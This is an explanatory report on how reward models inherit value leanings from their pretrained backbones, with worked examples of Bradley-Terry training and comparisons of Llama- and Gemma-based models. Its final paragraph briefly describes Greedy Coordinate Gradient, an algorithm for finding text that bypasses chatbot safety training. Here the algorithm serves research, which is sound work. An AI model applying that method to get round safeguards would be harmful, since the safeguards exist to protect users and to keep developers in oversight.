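# Biases a reward model inherits from its pretrained language model

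## How a reward model is built from a language model

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number meant to measure the answer's quality. It is mainly used to train chatbots. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and mark the better ones, and a developer trains a reward model to predict those choices. A second language model, the policy, then learns to write answers that score highly. The reward model replaces the human raters at this stage because no team of people could read everything the policy writes in training.

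Developers usually build a reward model by taking an existing language model, the backbone, and training it further on raters' choices. The reward model can therefore carry leanings that the backbone had before that training. Two reward models from one developer illustrate this possibility. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had them score one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. The one built on Google's Gemma scored "love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored "freedom" highest.

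Such leanings could spread widely, because many developers start from the same few pretrained models. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that in December 2024, more than half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench, a widely used public test of reward models, were built on a Llama 3 model.

### From predicting words to giving a score

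A pretrained language model has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large collection of text. At each position, the network computes a hidden state, a list of often a few thousand numbers that encodes the text so far. The final layer, called the unembedding layer, turns the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which has about 128,000 entries in Llama 3 and 256,000 in Gemma.

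These probabilities give two measures of how expected a text is. The log-likelihood of an answer is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to each token in turn. Perplexity is the exponential of minus the average log-probability per token. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, its log-likelihood is log(1/16), about −2.77, and its perplexity is the cube root of 16, about 2.5. This means that the model's uncertainty at each token was, on average, equivalent to a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens. Long texts have low log-likelihoods because they have more tokens, and perplexity corrects for that. Neither number measures quality. They are useful here because researchers can compute them for a backbone before training it on any preference labels.

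A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning trains it further on example prompts and good answers. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but the learning rate is typically 10 to 100 times smaller, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Reward models usually start from an instruction-tuned model. For instance, the reward models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) start from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and learn from human labels.

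The conversion itself is a small operation. The developer removes the unembedding layer and puts a reward head in its place, a layer that produces one number instead of a probability for every token. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, did this with GPT-3, and *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) still describes the same step. In symbols, the score of answer y to prompt x is

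r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

Here h(x, y) is the hidden state at the last token of the answer, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The dot means to multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) calls h the "preference representation" after training, but when training starts, h is the state from which the backbone would have predicted the next word.

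The head is tiny compared with the language model it is attached to. A Llama model with about a billion weights has hidden states of 2,048 numbers, so a plain linear head adds about 2,048 weights. *OR Else* (2026) used this backbone with a larger head of about one million weights and froze everything else, so the head could only reweigh and combine features that the language model already computed. More commonly, training also adjusts the backbone, by changing either all of its weights or a set of small add-on matrices (a technique called LoRA). The backbone can then form new features, though it starts from the old ones.

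### Learning from preference pairs

Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. The rater can also be a language model. GPT-4o judged the about 270,000 pairs in one of the preference sets that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used in *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench.

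To learn from such pairs, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. It says that the probability of a rater preferring one answer depends only on the gap between the two scores, through the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any gap to a number between 0 and 1. With y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the other, the Bradley-Terry loss on one pair is

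L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Training lowers this loss, and so raises the score of the preferred answer relative to the other.

Suppose hidden states had two entries instead of thousands. The preferred answer has h = (2, 1), the rejected one has h = (1, 3), and the head's current weights are w = (0.6, −0.1). The scores are then 1.1 and 0.3. The gap of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of 0.69 that a rater would choose the first answer, so the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. The loss would be 0.69 if the scores were equal and 1.17 if they were swapped.

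A training step moves w in the direction of the difference between the two hidden states, (1, −2), by an amount proportional to 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. With a step size of 0.1, the head becomes (0.631, −0.162), the gap widens to about 0.96 and the loss drops to 0.33. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly moves the head. At a gap of 3, for example, the factor of 0.31 shrinks to 0.05. The label decides the sign of the update, but its direction comes from the hidden states, which at the start of training come entirely from the pretrained backbone.

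The loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The zero point varies widely among released reward models. In the 2025 comparison by Christian and colleagues, the average score over all shared one-token answers to one question was about −30 in one model and about +17 in another. Raw scores from different reward models therefore can't be compared directly, so researchers compare rankings or gaps instead.

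The training is also brief. According to Lambert's textbook, reward models are most often trained for one pass over the data. Ouyang and colleagues found that theirs overfit quickly when trained for several passes, though Malik and colleagues found that a second pass sometimes helps. The training data consists of tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons, which is many orders of magnitude less than the pretraining data.

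### Three places a bias can come from

If a reward model consistently gives higher scores to one kind of answer, the raters may have preferred that kind. Their preferences depend partly on who they are and what instructions they receive. Of the InstructGPT contractors who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35. When labelling training data, the contractors had to put helpfulness to the user first. They also disagreed often, with any two of them giving the same verdict about 73% of the time. *RewardBench: Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling on accuracy for some older preference sets at 60 to 70% because of such disagreement.

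A reward model can also pick up a bias while learning preferences, even if no rater held that bias. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), which reworked the code of an earlier method, reports an extreme case. In the uncorrected data, a formatting quirk distinguished the chosen answer from the rejected one in every pair. The model learned the quirk, and its accuracy was about 0.98 on unseen pairs, which had the same quirk. With the data corrected, accuracy fell to about 0.59.

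In a less artificial example, some reward models give low scores to words for minority groups, such as "homosexual". Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear disproportionately in answers that raters rejected as unsafe. If so, the raters objected to abuse of these groups, and training attached part of the penalty to the words for the groups themselves.

The remaining source is the backbone, the pretrained language model. The associations it has learned and the probabilities it assigns to answers may partly persist after preference training.

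In principle, an experimenter can separate the three by changing one thing at a time. "Training" in the table below covers everything between the raters' judgments and the finished weights: the choice of pairs, how the code formats them, the loss, and the number of passes over the data.

| Where the bias comes from | Change only the labels | Change only the training | Change only the backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
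| Raters | The bias changes with them | It stays | It stays |
| Learning of preferences | It stays if the accidental cue is still there | It changes | It stays |
| Backbone | It largely stays | It may fade or persist | It changes |

An inherited bias is a difference in scoring that depends on the backbone when the labels and training method are held fixed. The cleanest test is to train two reward models from different backbones on the same preference pairs with the same settings. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did this with a Llama and a Gemma model in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, and Malik and colleagues did it with several backbones. Comparing reward models that others have released gives weaker evidence, because those models often also differ in data, developer and size.

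Even a clean comparison of two backbones cannot show which of their differences caused a gap between the resulting reward models. In the 2026 experiment, the Llama model had 3 billion parameters and the Gemma model 2 billion, and their vocabularies and pretraining data also differed. Chance also plays a part, because training runs that differ only in their random seed can end up with different quirks. To support a claim about a backbone family, a gap must recur across several of its members.

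The test also can't detect a bias that all backbones share. If every large text collection contains disparaging text about some group, every backbone may learn that bias, and swapping one for another won't reveal it. The low scores for minority groups appeared in reward models built on both Gemma and Llama. They could have come from the preference data, but they could equally have come from a bias that both backbones learned in pretraining.

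The training method may also help a bias inherited from the backbone persist. Some reward models keep the original word-predicting layer during preference training and add a penalty that preserves the backbone's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues think it conceivable that this helps the backbone's biases survive, though they did not test it separately.

A reward model can have a bias in this sense without being wrong. *RewardBench 2* includes questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. On these, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one and give the right answers similar scores. The question of whether freedom is greater than love, by contrast, has no answer key. If two reward models trained on identical labels rank the two words differently, something other than the labels caused the difference. That result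 doesn't show which ranking is better, or whether the raters would have agreed with either.

### Pretraining or instruction tuning

A bias inherited from the backbone may come from pretraining, when the backbone learned to predict words from a large body of text. It may equally come from instruction tuning, which uses a far smaller set of example answers that a company chose with a certain tone and certain values in mind.

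Instruction tuning often involves several stages. Tülu 3, an openly documented model built on Llama 3.1, was trained first on example answers, then with direct preference optimization (which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model), and then with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A reward model built from the final model starts with weights already shaped by an earlier set of preference labels. The apparent influence of the language model may therefore come partly from the raters who produced those labels.

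To separate the effects of the stages, one has to compare models from the same lineage, meaning the chain of models from which a given model descends. In early work, Ouyang and colleagues reported similar results whether the reward model started from pretrained GPT-3 or from the version tuned on example answers, which suggested that the stage hardly matters. Malik and colleagues got a different result with newer models. They built reward models from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and four of its tuned descendants, using the same preference data for each, and every descendant gave a more accurate reward model than the pretrained original. Both findings concern performance, and the starting stage could affect a reward model's leaning towards one value or another differently.

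The evidence for values is less direct. The 2026 study by Christian and colleagues found the contrast between Llama and Gemma in the word probabilities of both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned models, so the leaning existed before instruction tuning. But all the reward models it trained started from instruction-tuned backbones, so those training runs could not show how much of the leaning would reach a reward model built directly from a pretrained model.

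## Why preference labels leave room for the backbone's leanings

Preference training can correct one of the backbone's leanings only if the labels are relevant to it. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the score gap between the two answers in each training pair, so two reward models with the same gaps have the same loss, however differently they score other answers. If no training pair contrasts an answer about freedom with an answer about love, the loss doesn't directly constrain how the trained model ranks the two.

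Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models differ where the labels do not constrain them. They pretrained five versions of Google's T5 language model at each of three sizes. The versions of each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each version five times on the same preference data, again varying the seed, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

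The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs similar to their training data. At the largest size, their accuracy averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on helpful dialogue, with a standard deviation of 0.6. But when each reward model scored 16 new answers sampled from a policy, two models from different pretraining runs gave their top scores to different answers more than half the time. Reward models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often. The preference labels therefore didn't fully determine how the models scored new answers, and pretraining accounted for some of the remaining variation. The pretraining runs used the same recipe and differed only in their random seeds, so this experiment can't show that whole families of backbones lean in consistent directions.

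### Training only the head

The mechanism is easiest to see when the backbone is frozen and training changes only the reward head. Write d for the feature difference of a pair, meaning the hidden state of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one:

d = h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)

The gap in scores is then w · d. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences, and with a frozen backbone it is ordinary logistic regression with d as the input. As in the earlier worked example, each step of gradient descent adds a positive multiple of some training pair's d to the head. If the head starts at zero, then after any number of steps

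w = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

where d₁ to dₙ are the feature differences of the training pairs and the coefficients a₁ to aₙ are all positive or zero. In other words, the head stays within the span of the training differences, the set of vectors that one can build by scaling them and adding them up. On a new pair with feature difference d′, the gap in scores is

w · d′ = a₁(d₁ · d′) + a₂(d₂ · d′) + … + aₙ(dₙ · d′)

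*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) derives the single-step version of this formula. Each product dᵢ · d′ measures how far the new pair differs in the same direction as training pair i. The label sets only the product's sign, and the backbone sets its size. If d′ is at right angles to every training difference, the gap is zero and the reward model scores both responses equally. Otherwise, a training label carries over to the new pair to the extent that the backbone represents the two pairs' differences as similar.

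### An illustration with two backbones

Suppose, with invented numbers, that hidden states have two entries and that every training pair contrasts a correct answer with an incorrect one that is equally warm in tone. Subtracting the incorrect answer's hidden state from the correct one's always gives (1, 0.5) in backbone A and (1, −0.5) in backbone B. In both backbones, making an answer warmer without changing its correctness increases only the second entry. Backbone A therefore represents correct answers as slightly warmer than incorrect ones, perhaps because its pretraining data included many patient teachers, while backbone B represents them as slightly colder.

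The head's weight vector w starts at zero, so training can only extend it in the direction of the one difference present in the training pairs. Suppose training stops at w = 2(1, 0.5) = (2, 1) in A and at w = 2(1, −0.5) = (2, −1) in B. The gap on a training pair is then 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5 in A and 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 2.5 in B. Both reward models give the rater's choice a probability of 0.92 and have a loss of 0.08, so no test on pairs of this kind can distinguish them.

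For a new pair whose answers differ only in warmth, d′ = (0, 1), and the gap is 1 in A and −1 in B. The first reward model therefore prefers the warm answer with probability 0.73, and the second with probability 0.27. No rater expressed a view on warmth, and the entire difference comes from how the two backbones represent correctness.

Labels that cover warmth would make the two reward models agree. Suppose the developer adds pairs that differ only in warmth, and raters choose the warm answer half the time. Training on these pairs pushes the second weight towards zero. With either backbone, a head of (2.5, 0) gives a score gap of 2.5 on correctness and 0 on warmth. If raters choose the warm answer 73% of the time instead, A's head can stay at (2, 1), while B's has to change to about (3, 1). Both models then have gaps of 2.5 and 1. The heads differ because they compensate for different backbones,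 but the score gaps match the raters' preferences in both models.

### How well the argument fits real training

Real preference sets contain tens of thousands of pairs that differ in many ways. A hidden state with 2,048 entries has fewer dimensions than that, so the training differences will usually span the whole space, and the head can in principle learn any direction. But the pairs may cover some directions only thinly, and one or two passes over the data change the head's weights very little along those directions. If so, more preference data should gradually weaken the backbone's influence. Consistent with this, Christian and colleagues found in 2026 that the gap between their Llama and Gemma reward models narrowed as the number of pairs grew.

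The assumption that the head starts at zero is also a simplification, since developers usually give it random initial weights. Plain gradient descent doesn't change any part of those weights that lies outside the span, which adds differences between reward models that are unrelated to the backbone. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten heads trained on one frozen Gemma backbone with the same preference data still gave scores that differed by more than a constant offset.

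The starting weights matter less if training runs long enough. Razin and colleagues prove this for a frozen backbone when some head can rank every training pair correctly. From any starting point, gradient descent with a small enough step size then turns the head towards the direction of the max-margin head, the shortest w that gives every training pair a gap of at least 1. This direction depends only on the labels and the backbone's hidden states.

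Most developers also use the Adam optimizer or a variant of it, which rescales each entry of the update separately and so can take the head out of the exact span. This doesn't necessarily reduce the backbone's influence. In the illustration, Adam would make the two weights equal in size. At the same training gap of 2.5, the weights would be about (1.67, 1.67) in A and (1.67, −1.67) in B, and the probabilities of preferring the warm answer would move further apart, to 0.84 and 0.16.

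The backbone also affects how much effect each label has. The update to the head is proportional to the length of d, so pairs that the backbone represents as far apart move the head more. That update increases the reward gap between the pair's two answers in proportion to the square of that length. If the answers in one pair are a tenth as far apart as those in another, and the model is equally wrong about both pairs, the closer pair's gap increases only a hundredth as much from its own update.

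Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Distance Distracts* that the size of the head's update follows this rule exactly, while distance gives only an upper bound on the size of the backbone's update. On RewardBench, they found that among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, updates grew with the distance between the answers. Reasoning pairs, in which a correct solution and a flawed one may differ by a single step, had the smallest distances and the smallest updates. Safety pairs, in which one answer may refuse a request and the other comply, were much further apart.

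As a remedy, Xie and colleagues gave close pairs more weight and distant pairs less. In training runs with a Gemma and a Llama backbone, this improved reasoning results by more than 5% in the best cases. So if a backbone represents a contrast only weakly, a reward model built on it will learn that contrast slowly, even from good labels. The experiments measured accuracy, so applying this to values such as warmth is an inference.

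### Training the whole backbone

The span argument weakens when training also changes the backbone, as it usually does, because the feature differences are no longer fixed and new features can separate properties that the old ones mixed. In the illustration, training could in principle teach backbone B to represent correctness without coldness. But the correctness labels provide little training signal for this change, because B already fits them as well as A does.

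*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a simple case, a two-layer linear network whose first layer is pretrained. When gradient descent trains both layers, it changes the features only along input directions that the training data spans, so inputs orthogonal to all of these keep exactly their pretrained features. A form of the span argument therefore still holds, but it applies to the inputs instead of the feature differences.

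The mixture of old and new features can reduce accuracy on unfamiliar data, because the head adapts to the changed features of the training data but receives unchanged features elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues found that, across ten image-recognition benchmarks, training the whole network instead of the head alone raised average accuracy on familiar data from 83% to 85% but lowered it on unfamiliar data from 66% to 59%.

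A reward model is far from a two-layer linear network, so this result is only a guide. In a transformer, the same weights process every text, so an update on one prompt can change the features of an unrelated one. Razin and colleagues note that training all the weights adds terms to their update formula, which depend on the architecture and are hard to interpret. The original term remains, so the outcome of full training still depends on the backbone, though it is harder to predict from the backbone's geometry.

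### From rewards to probabilities and back

A backbone's leanings appear in the probabilities it gives to answers as well as in its hidden states, and a standard result from reinforcement learning connects such probabilities to rewards.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the policy π earns the reward but pays a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model it started from. For a given prompt x, the aim is to maximize

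E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ reference)

The expectation E is over answers y that the policy writes. The KL term is the average of log(π / reference) over the same answers, and the positive number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy turns out to be

π*(y | x) = reference(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of reference(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

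r(x, y) = λ log( π*(y | x) / reference(y | x) ) + λ log Z(x)

Substituting this expression for r in the objective cancels the reference model and leaves

λ log Z(x) − λ KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. The equation for the reward is useful in its own right. With c(x) for the term λ log Z(x), which is the same for all answers to a prompt, it becomes

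r(x, y) = λ log( policy / reference ) + c(x)

The reward is λ times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, plus a constant c(x) that cancels out of every Bradley-Terry comparison.

Many publications write β where this report writes λ, but they use β in two ways. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, use it for the strength of the penalty. Christian and colleagues use it for the inverse, so the penalty in their objective has strength 1/β. They then multiply the log-ratio by β where their definition calls for 1/β, an error that changes the scale of the reward but not the ranking of the answers.

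Suppose we apply the formula to the two reward models from the illustration, with λ = 0.5 and a reference model that gives the warm and plain answers equal probability. A's reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the warm answer by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4, which raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.88. B's reward lowers it to 0.12. The policies differ more than the reward models' own preferences of 0.73 and 0.27 because dividing by a λ below 1 widens the reward gap.

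One can also work backward from the two probabilities to A's reward gap. The log-ratio is log(0.88/0.5), or about 0.57, for the warm answer and log(0.12/0.5), or about −1.43, for the plain one. Their difference is 2, and multiplying it by λ gives the gap of 1.

The formula also applies to two language models when neither was trained from the other by reinforcement learning, provided that neither gives zero probability to an answer the other might produce. With the first model as the reference and the second as the policy, the formula gives the reward that would turn the first into the second. Christian and colleagues did this with Llama and Gemma models, using a log-ratio weighted by the two models' average probability. This reward describes how the two backbones differ, but it doesn't by itself predict the scores of a reward model built on either one, because converting a language model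 into a reward model usually discards the layer that produces the probabilities.

### Reading the reward from a head or from probabilities

Direct preference optimization trains a language model with the Bradley-Terry loss, but replaces the score r(x, y) with the log-ratio λ log(policy / reference). The trained model can then also rank answers by this log-ratio. Researchers call this score an implicit reward, and call a reward model with a separate head explicit. Both kinds can start from the same backbone and learn from the same pairs with the same loss, so comparing them shows how much depends on where in the backbone one reads the reward.

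Lin and colleagues compared explicit and implicit reward models with Gemma and Mistral backbones of 2 and 7 billion parameters. On test data like the training data, neither had a real advantage, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On data from other sources, the explicit model was more accurate over 90% of the time. Across five settings with shifted data, the implicit models' accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

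One proposed explanation was that an implicit reward model must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them, which is harder. Razin and colleagues ruled this out with a puzzle whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. A solution is a route through a network of ten points that visits each point once and returns to the start. After training on 1,000 such networks, an implicit reward model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly above the explicit model's 98.0%, even though it could not produce any valid routes itself.

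The main experiment used six instruction-tuned backbones from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained an explicit and an implicit reward model from each, using three random seeds and updating all the weights. One set of runs used 2,000 pairs of general chat answers, and another used 1,000 pairs of mathematical solutions. The table gives the average accuracy.

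| Training pairs | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New pairs from the same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

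The explicit models did better when the wording changed within the same subject, but not when the subject itself changed. After training on chat, the implicit models were clearly better on code (83.0% versus 75.4%) and on one of the two mathematics tests (73.7% versus 51.3%). Razin and colleagues leave the reason for this reversal open.

Explicit and implicit reward models differ in their sensitivity to wording because training changes their scores differently. With a frozen backbone, an explicit model's score for a new answer changes according to how its hidden state lines up with those of the training answers. For an implicit model, the change also depends on the exact tokens. Probabilities at each position must add up to 1, so raising the probability of "yes" lowers that of "certainly". A label in favor of one phrasing can therefore lower the reward of another phrasing with the same meaning.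 For one-word answers, an implicit model on a frozen backbone provably stays at exactly 50% accuracy on words that did not occur as answers in training.

A small experiment isolated this effect. Each prompt contained a statement and the question of whether the model agreed with it. The preferred answers were four stock phrases of agreement, and the rejected answers were four phrases of disagreement. After training, both explicit and implicit reward models ranked these phrases perfectly. On new phrases with the same meanings, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right about 2% of the time, far below chance, because training had pushed their scores for the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

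Two other differences between the designs do not explain the gap. An implicit reward depends on hidden states throughout the answer, while a standard head uses only the last one. The implicit reward also subtracts the reference model's log-probability. The pattern stayed the same when the researchers used one Llama backbone to train an explicit model on the average of all the hidden states and an implicit model without the reference term.

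The weakness is specific to rewards computed from the probabilities of the answer's own tokens, and doesn't extend to every reward based on a probability. Some reward models show the backbone an answer, ask whether it is correct, and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. In the chat experiment, these models reached 66.6% on the paraphrased and translated pairs, level with the explicit models.

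The most informative result about inherited bias comes from backbones before any reward training. Razin and colleagues calculated the max-margin head from these backbones' hidden states for the stock phrases of agreement and disagreement, then applied it to the paraphrases. It ranked all of them correctly with instruction-tuned backbones and about 97% with pretrained ones. The backbones already represented the different ways of agreeing as similar, so labels on a few phrases were enough to rank the others. In the illustration, warmth affects the score in the same way, because backbone A represents correct answers and warm answers as partly alike.

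## Differences among released reward models

If a backbone's biases survive preference training, released reward models with different backbones should rank the same answers differently. In 2025, Christian and colleagues looked for such differences with a method they call exhaustive token search. They gave a reward model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Sorting the scores shows which one-token answers the model rates highest and lowest, without sampling answers from a language model.

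They applied the method to ten reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard of January 2025. Nine were among the top 20, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters. Four have a Gemma 2 backbone and six have one from the Llama 3 series.

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" described earlier comes from two of these models, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and a 3-billion-parameter Llama that a developer listed as Ray2333 trained on the same preference data. After "love", the Gemma model's top answers include "wonder", "hope", "bliss" and "sonder", the realization that every passerby has a life as complex as one's own. The Llama model's top answer, "freedom", scored 3.36, only slightly above "LOVE" at 3.25, on a scale that went down to about −11.4. Its other top answers include "opportunity" and "discovery".

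The two lists seem to differ even more at the bottom, partly because the models have different vocabularies. The Gemma model's lowest scores went to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model's went mostly to fragments of computer code. Llama has many code tokens that Gemma lacks. Among the tokens in both vocabularies, about half of the Llama model's lowest 20 are ordinary words, many of them also about violence or minority groups. Comparisons between backbones therefore need to use the roughly 85,500 shared tokens.

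### How much of the variation follows the backbone

Christian and colleagues compared how the ten models ranked the tokens, one pair at a time (45 pairs). They measured similarity with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. They then used regression to test how well each of four factors predicted the similarity of a pair's rankings: whether the two models shared a backbone family, whether they shared a developer, how close they were in size and how close they stood on the leaderboard.

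Each factor predicted the outcome when used alone. Christian and colleagues (2026) reported that the backbone accounted for 27% of the variance. When all four factors were included in one regression, however, leaderboard position had almost all of the explanatory power, and the backbone was no longer significant at the 5% level. The best-fitting regression kept both leaderboard position (coefficient 0.69) and backbone (0.05), and explained 80% of the variance.

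This result is hard to interpret because models in the sample that rank close together mostly have the same backbone and a similar size. The three Gemma models with 27 billion parameters ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th. Three Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters ranked 10th, 11th and 12th, the other Llama models 17th, 19th and 20th, and the small Gemma model 31st. The 27% may therefore include effects of size and quality, while the regression with all four factors may attribute effects of the backbone to leaderboard position.

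### Agency and communion

The 2025 comparison covered all tokens, most of which have nothing to do with values. In 2026, Christian and colleagues tested the same ten models again using word lists from psychology. One list, the Big Two dictionary, sorts words by two broad dimensions of human motivation. Agency concerns individual goals and achievement, with words such as "success", "skills" and "capability". Communion concerns relationships with others, with words such as "love", "friends" and "relationships".

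The researchers also expanded the single question into 54 variants. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst, with wording changes such as "greatest" to "best" or "ever" to "of all time". For each model and prompt, they ranked the words by score and took the median rank of the agency words and of the communion words.

On the positive prompts, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. On the negative prompts, which asked what the worst thing is, the Llama models ranked communion words higher and the Gemma models ranked agency words higher.

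The reversal suggests that the scores reflect whether a word names something good or bad. Most of the ten models give higher scores to common words, and a reward model might favor certain words for similar reasons unrelated to the question. If that explained the scores, the same words would rank higher on both kinds of prompt.

The average differences between the two groups of models were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The groups overlap a great deal. If the values in both followed a bell curve, a random value from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

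The top of the ranking matters most for training, because a policy learns to produce the answers that score highest. Among the ten highest-scoring shared tokens, the Gemma models had on average 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Within the Llama models' top ten, communion words had an average rank of 3.75, compared with 6.67 for agency words. So the Llama models favor agency more than the Gemma models do, but they still favor communion over agency.

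The full lists from 2025 show the same thing. Some form of "love" came first in eight of the ten models, including four of the six Llama models. In the Llama model from the developer Skywork, "LIFE" came first and "LOVE" second. "Freedom" came first only in the Llama model with 3 billion parameters. It was among the top 20 tokens in three of the six Llama models and in none of the Gemma models.

### Moral foundations

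Christian and colleagues repeated the test with the second edition of the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which lists words for five moral concerns: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. They used only the words for virtues, so the authority list includes "respect", "tradition" and "obedience" but no words for rebellion. The table shows which group of models ranked each kind of word higher.

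| Words | Higher on "best thing" prompts | Higher on "worst thing" prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Llama | Gemma |
| Communion | Gemma | Llama |
| Care | Gemma | Llama |
| Authority | Llama | Llama |
| Loyalty | Gemma | Gemma |
| Sanctity | Gemma | Gemma |
| Fairness | Llama | No significant difference |

Of the five lists, only care shows the reversal found for agency and communion. The Llama models ranked authority words higher both as the best thing and as the worst thing. This doesn't show that they value authority more, because they may give these words higher scores whatever the question. The same applies to the Gemma models with loyalty and sanctity. The backbone is associated with differences on all five lists, but only the care result is as strong evidence about values as the agency and communion result.

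### What ten models can show

The ten models come from only five developers, and two of the four Gemma models are successive versions of the same Skywork model. Size is also confounded with backbone, since three of the Gemma models have 27 billion parameters and all the Llama models have between 3 and 8 billion. A difference between the two groups could therefore come from size, and the one small Gemma model is the only check on this.

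Using more prompts doesn't solve this problem, because the 54 variants are close paraphrases and every answer comes from one of the same ten models. The main statistical model in the 2026 study accounts for this by grouping the data by reward model, but the follow-up permutation tests seem not to. These tests shuffle the labels "Llama" and "Gemma" at random and count how often the shuffled data shows a difference at least as large as the real one. There are only 210 ways to give four of ten models the label "Gemma", so shuffling whole models can't produce a p-value below about 0.005. Several of the reported values are below 0.001, so the tests must have treated results from the same model as separate observations. The tests show that these ten models differ reliably across prompts, but they are weaker evidence about Llama and Gemma reward models in general.

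Models from the same developer help, because they are more likely to share data and methods. Three developers contributed reward models with both backbones:

| Developer | Top answers with Gemma | Top answers with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Ray2333 | 2B: "love", "felicity", "sonder", "wonder" | 3B: "freedom", "love", "life"; 8B: "love", "subjective", "life" |
| Skywork | 27B (both versions): "love", "joy", "life", "bliss" | 8B: "life", "love", "disputed", "opinion" |
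| nicolinho | 27B: "love", "joy", "potential", "life" | 8B: "love", "life", "happiness", "freedom" |

Ray2333's models with 2 and 3 billion parameters make the most informative pair, since they are close in size and learned from the same preferences, and they also show the clearest contrast. But Ray2333 used the method described earlier that keeps the backbone's word-predicting layer, which may help the backbone's leanings persist. Ray2333's larger Llama model doesn't have "freedom" among its top 20 tokens, so the backbone family alone doesn't determine the top answer.

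The Skywork pair suggests a different contrast, because its Llama model gives high scores to words that avoid answering the question, such as "disputed", "opinion", "debated" and "depends". Such words are among the top 20 in four of the six Llama models and in none of the Gemma models. This difference may be as consistent as the one in agency and communion, but a word list designed for those can't measure it. It could also be an effect of model size, because it doesn't appear in the smallest Llama model.

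### Longer answers

People rarely ask chatbots for one-word answers, and a reward model that scores "freedom" highly as a single word may not favor essays about freedom. Testing every answer of several tokens is impractical, since even two tokens from Llama's vocabulary can be combined in about 16 billion ways. Christian and colleagues instead used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm designed to find text that bypasses a chatbot's safety training. It starts from an arbitrary string and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the reward model's gradients to find swaps that should raise the score.

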